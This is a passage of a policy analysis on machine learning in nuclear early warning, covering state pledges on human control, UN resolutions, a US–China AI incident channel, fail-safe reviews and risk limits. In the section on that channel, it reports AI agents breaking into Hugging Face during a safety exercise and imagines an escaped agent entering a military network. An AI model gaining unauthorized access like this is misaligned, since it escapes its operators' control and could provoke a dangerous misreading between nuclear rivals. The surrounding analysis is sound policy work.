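A country can also replace aging satellites, radars and computers without adopting AI, and still use hand-written rules to assess a launch. NORAD's repairs after the June 1980 alarms required no machine learning. To justify its added risks, machine learning would have to do better than a modern system without it. No public study seems to have made that comparison.

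Developers could reduce some of the added risk with the "multi-model rule" that Shaw and colleagues describe, which would combine the results of distinct models by voting. Suppose each of three models mistakes a harmless event for an attack in 10 percent of difficult cases, and an alert requires two of them to agree. If their errors were independent, the voting system would raise a false alert in 2.8 percent of those cases. If all three had learned from the same flawed simulation, the rate could stay close to 10 percent. One specialist interviewed for the study stressed the need to create and check simulated data with great care.

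AI could also make false alerts less common without judging whether an attack is happening. The Federation of American Scientists lists maintenance among the lower-risk uses in its policy options. A program might learn to recognize signs that a computer or communications link is about to fail, so that technicians could replace parts before they send false data. It would miss some failures, because a chip can break without warning. If it wrongly predicted a failure, a technician would usually replace a part that still worked.

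## Which safeguards have states adopted, and which have been proposed?

No treaty limits how militaries use AI in early warning. Several nuclear powers have promised that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons, but most of these promises concern the decision to launch and barely cover the warnings that leaders act on.

### What each nuclear-armed state has promised

France, Britain and the United States made the broadest promise in 2022, in a working paper for a review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They said they would keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, wording that General Cotton later repeated to the Senate. "Informing" could cover early warning, but the three governments have not said which actions they consider critical. For example, a program that hides most false tracks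 from operators affects what a president eventually hears, but a government could still call it routine data processing.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. Their wording would still allow AI to detect an attack, assess it and draft the possible responses, as long as a person made the decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

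Even this was hard to get. The Los Angeles Times reported that when American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland earlier in 2024, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

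In December 2024, the US Congress declared in its annual defense law that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy with no penalty attached, and it concerns what happens after the president decides. A 2023 bill that would have barred federal money for nuclear launches by AI without meaningful human control expired without becoming law.

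India told a UN disarmament debate on October 19, 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Ballawar's *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (2026) finds the same view in a statement India made earlier that year at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva.

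Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not seem to have published comparable pledges. Such a pledge would be awkward for Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law instead provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the country's nuclear command. This may mean that officers would carry out a plan approved in advance, without any computer making the decision, but the law does not specify this.

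Kahn (2022), in *Mending the “Broken Arrow”*, argued that all nuclear-armed states already agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, so a joint declaration would require no concessions. She also proposed keeping people involved in early warning and keeping nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms such as drones. She wrote that no country then used machine learning in early warning, so no state would have to give anything up. If SciTec's description of its software is accurate, the United States now uses machine learning in early warning.

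### The United Nations and the NPT

The UN General Assembly first voted on AI in nuclear command in 2025. On December 1, it adopted a resolution proposed by Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. No nuclear-weapon state recognized by the NPT voted in favor (RSIS, 2026), though China abstained rather than voting against.

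The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that states maintain human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. The resolution is not legally binding.

The resolution's preamble mentions hallucinations, misleading outputs, intrusion, automation bias and shorter response times, all of which could contribute to a person ordering a launch by mistake. But the only remedy the resolution demands is human control and oversight. A government could comply by keeping an officer at every step, even if the officer had no independent way to check the software.

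France and Britain voted against the resolution even though they had already endorsed its principle and the text takes note of their pledge. They may have objected partly because it describes the elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use and asks nuclear states to report on their policies. Neither country opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 votes to 5, so they don't seem to object to the UN discussing the subject.

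The United States opposed both resolutions. It objected that the companion resolution could lead to a global regime with centralized control over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, concludes that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit what the nuclear resolution can achieve.

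The companion resolution led to an informal meeting on military AI as a whole, held in Geneva on June 15–17, 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. The meeting was an exchange of views and could not impose rules.

The NPT has produced even less. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the treaty's 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus. Its members therefore adopted no final document, which could have included a commitment on AI. The 2022 conference, where France, Britain and the United States presented their working paper, also failed to reach consensus.

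The Assembly's agenda for the session that began in September 2026 again included AI in nuclear command. The Assembly was due to adopt at least one of that session's disarmament resolutions in early December, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026). Public reporting doesn't make clear whether members voted on a new AI resolution. A second vote would mean more if a state that voted against the 2025 resolution changed sides than if a few more non-nuclear states joined the majority.

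### The US–China channel for AI incidents

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Both sides planned their next exchange for November.

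The US-China alert channel was still under development in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). There seems to be no public confirmation that the November exchange took place.

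The White House gave no starting date for the channel, and the Greek technology site InfoCom noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel was an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

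Early notice of AI incidents could help keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was supposed to be a safety exercise. If an escaped agent got into a Chinese military network instead, Chinese officers might mistake it for an American attempt to blind their warning system. An early message from Washington could offer another explanation, with technical details for the Chinese to check. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

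The US-China channel for exchanging technical reports on AI accidents would probably help less with a false missile alert. Its staff may not be able to reach a president within minutes, and American officers could not identify an error inside China's software. To handle a false alert, the two governments would need a direct line between military commanders or leaders.

### What a promise of human control leaves out

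All three kinds of mistaken escalation can happen without anyone breaking the promise Biden and Xi made. A president would still be making the decision personally if the launch was a response to a false alert, a fake attack that an intruder planted in the warning system, or a conventional strike that looked like the start of a nuclear one. Human reviewers may not catch the error, for the reasons given in the previous sections.

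The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) argues that asking about human control is not enough, because AI supports intelligence, cyber operations and targeting as well as nuclear command. If leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or have so little time that they must rely on AI to keep up, it is unclear how much control they have.

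Governments also mean different things by "control". *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that one state may mean a human in the loop and another a human on the loop, who supervises the system and can intervene. In early warning, such a supervisor could easily run out of time to notice an error and step in.

Despite these gaps, the pledges would rule out connecting an early warning system directly to an automatic launch system, the arrangement in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment. A public promise also gives officers and legislators something to cite if a later government wants to automate more.

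A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union deals with warning more directly. It requires each side to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, when this could create a risk of nuclear war. The requirement applies whether or not AI is involved. China is not a party to the agreement, and extending a similar commitment to China would probably do more to make early warning safer than another statement about who makes the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

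### Which measures would address which error?

Many of the proposed safeguards address only one or two of the three pathways. Some also need a rival's cooperation.

| Measure | Error it mainly addresses | Can one state adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate satellite and radar assessments | False alert | Yes |
| Tests with simulated false alerts | False alert | Yes |
| Fail-safe reviews and supplier checks | Tampering, and some false alerts | Yes |
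| Launch notifications | False alert and misread threshold | Partly |
| Hotlines | All three | No |
| Shared definitions | Misread threshold | No |
| More time to decide | All three | Partly |

A government can keep its satellite and radar channels separate without negotiating with other states. It could also announce that it would never launch unless officers had seen the satellite and radar assessments separately. That might reassure a rival who worries about false alerts, but an enemy would also learn that destroying the radars could delay retaliation. Governments that keep their launch policies vague are therefore more likely to adopt such a rule in secret.

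Testing is easier to discuss openly. Su and colleagues suggest backing principles such as accountability and safety with technical standards and reliability tests. For example, two rivals could agree on a test for whether a warning program becomes overconfident when radar data is missing, and then each run it privately on their own software. Neither would learn the other's results, but engineers on both sides could find a fault they might otherwise miss.

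### Fail-safe reviews and supplier checks

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to conduct a fail-safe review that takes AI into account. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how a country's nuclear weapons and related systems could fail. The Pentagon commissioned one in 1990, and in 2021 Congress ordered another, which was to cover attack warning as well as weapons and command systems.

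The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI undermines three assumptions that may have guided earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. A new review would have to find out where AI is already in use, including in intelligence tools outside the nuclear system. Reviewers might take one sentence from a presidential briefing and trace it back through every summary and database to the original measurement. If they couldn't trace it, an intruder might be able to alter the information without anyone noticing.

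Independent review matters because the people who run a system have an incentive to believe it is safe, as the Pentagon program officials did when they dismissed the results of hacking tests. The timing of reviews is a bigger problem, because a country that reviewed its warning software every five years and updated it every month would install about 59 updates between reviews. Military engineers would need to repeat the most important tests after each update and after any change to the training data.

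Checks on suppliers would have to cover more than who sent an update. In the SolarWinds attack, the malicious updates carried the company's genuine digital signature because the intruders had added their code before the company signed the updates. One defense is to have two teams separately turn the same source code into a finished program and check that the results are identical. This could reveal code inserted during that process, but not poisoned training data. To check for poisoned data, the military would need a contractual right to inspect where the data came from and who had altered it.

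States could also promise not to enter each other's warning networks, but a state that found an intruder could not easily tell whether it came from a state that had made the promise or from a third party.

### Notifications, hotlines and shared definitions

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, and to specify the launch and impact areas. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles. In 1995, Norway's notice of a rocket launch never reached the Russian radar crew. To avoid a repeat, militaries could send notices directly to the software that displays each track.

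In 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to a more ambitious plan, a center in Moscow where American and Russian officers would sit together and share launch data from their warning systems. It never opened, for lack of political support. The center could have exposed a false alert in one country's software, because the other country's satellites would probably have shown no launch. In a crisis, though, each side might have suspected the other of hiding a real attack.

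Hotlines are most useful when one side might misread a conventional strike as crossing a nuclear threshold, because leaders may have hours to explain what the strike was for. But they work only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Regular use in peacetime might make officials more willing to answer in a crisis, which is one argument for building the AI-incident channel even if it never carries a nuclear message.

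Governments would also have to agree on what their promises cover. According to Su and colleagues, the American definition of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, while in China the term mainly means software and applications for technical command systems. If both countries promised to keep humans in control of NC3, American officials might think the promise covered warning satellites while Chinese officials did not. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear states identify which features of AI systems they consider destabilizing. A shared list could include programs that select targets without information on whether a radar or missile also has a nuclear role.

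### More time to decide

Extra time would help with all three errors. Officers could wait for radar data, technicians could inspect a suspicious program, and leaders could ask a rival what a strike meant. According to News India Times, India has sponsored a UN resolution since 1998 that criticizes keeping nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert, and it advocates de-alerting. De-alerting means making physical or procedural changes so that weapons take longer to launch, such as storing warheads away from their missiles.

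The usual objection to de-alerting is that it could make a crisis worse. The 2010 US review of nuclear policy rejected it partly because an enemy might attack before the weapons were ready again. Each side might also interpret the other's efforts to return its forces to alert as preparations to strike. This is a serious problem for missiles in silos, but less so for submarines at sea.

A state with secure submarines could avoid this problem by keeping its weapons ready but giving up launch on warning. But it might then lose its silos in a real attack, and its leaders would have to believe that the submarines were enough.

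### A numerical limit on the risk

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes judging a nuclear command system by how likely it is to cause a mistaken launch, whether or not it uses AI. States would first agree that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war. They would then set a measurable limit, such as an annual risk of accidental launch below one in 10 million.

Saltini and Pan took the idea from the regulation of nuclear power plants. American regulators originally listed the safety features a reactor had to have. After a 1975 study of reactor accidents and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they relied more on probabilities, and by 1986 they had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. A rule of this kind lets engineers choose how to meet it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares it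 to requiring a parachute to open above 5,000 feet without specifying whether a cord or an automatic device opens it.

Analysts would apply a limit to nuclear command by drawing an event tree, which starts with one fault and branches at each safeguard that could stop it. Saltini and Pan give the example of AI that hallucinates data about a threat. Backup systems might correct the data, or operators might check it against the original source. If both safeguards fail, the data could lead to a recommendation to strike.

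Suppose, with invented numbers, that this happens once a year. Automatic checks miss the error in one case in 100, operators miss it in one in 10 of the remaining cases, and leaders launch in one in 100 of the cases that reach them:

1 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 a year

This is 100 times the proposed limit, so the military would have to remove the AI tool or strengthen the safeguards. It would also have to add up the risks from every other kind of fault.

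This method is useful because it applies equally to a neural network and a 46-cent chip, and because it requires a military to state how well it thinks each safeguard works. Engineers can test some of those claims. If the automatic checks caught every one of about 300 simulated errors, that would show with the usual 95 percent confidence that they fail in no more than about one case in 100. For the operators' rate of one in 10, about 30 realistic drills without a miss would be enough.

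The last number is the hard one to establish, because nobody can run 300 real crises to find out how often leaders would launch. Nobody can confirm the total by waiting, either, since it would take about 30 million years without a mistaken launch to show directly that the annual risk was below one in 10 million.

Experience with reactors is also a reason to be cautious about very small calculated risks. The world's power reactors have operated for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years and have had two accidents with very large radioactive releases, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Both involved combinations of events that designers had not adequately prepared for. Two such accidents in that time is about 100 times as often as the American benchmark would allow, though this doesn't show that the benchmark failed, because neither plant was subject to American rules.

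The proposed limit is also far below existing estimates of the risk. Barrett and colleagues calculated a median risk of 0.9 percent a year, which is 90,000 times higher than the limit. Even the low end of their range, 0.02 percent, is 2,000 times higher. Their inputs were weak, but a government that claimed to meet the limit would have to explain why its own inputs were so much better. It would also be tempted to choose inputs that produced a low estimate.

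Saltini and Pan acknowledge that risk assessment handles human and organizational failures poorly, and that states may find they can't calculate the risk confidently. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that promises of human control are not enough. That seems a good reason to do the analysis, but a weak one for putting the figure of one in 10 million in an agreement.

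Their broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk, looks more practical because analysts can compare a warning center's risk with and without a new program more reliably than they can calculate its total risk. A limit on accidental launches would also leave out much of the danger from misread thresholds, because a leader who launches nuclear weapons in response to a real conventional strike has not done so by accident.

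### Could anyone verify limits on military software?

The most common objection to limits on military AI is that states couldn't check whether rivals were obeying them. Satellite images show how many missile silos a country has, but not what software its computers are running. Inspectors who examined the software might learn how to attack it, and the country could install a different version after they left. A numerical limit would be even harder to verify, because inspectors would need to know how the country's entire warning and command system worked.

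Saltini and Pan propose that states agree on broad safety goals, because they accept that rules about particular kinds of AI would be exceedingly difficult to verify. States would then avoid arguing over whether a certain program is allowed, but each side would still need a way to check whether the other had met the goals. Saltini and Pan add that preventing an accidental launch is ultimately each nuclear state's own responsibility.

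Secretly building more missiles than a treaty allows may give a state an advantage over its rival, but secretly skipping tests of its warning software mostly increases its own chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. A state therefore has a reason to keep separate sensor channels, check its suppliers and conduct fail-safe reviews whether or not its rival does. Governments may still neglect these measures because they are expensive or slow down a new system. Legislators and independent reviewers with security clearances can check for such neglect, as can a rival's inspectors.

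Verification matters more when a country could gain by breaking its promise, as it could with a promise not to launch on warning or not to use AI to track a rival's mobile launchers. The rival would be unwise to rely on such a promise alone, and would want submarines or other forces that could survive an attack if the promise were broken. Launch notifications are much easier to verify, because each side can use its satellites to check whether the other's missile launches match its notices.
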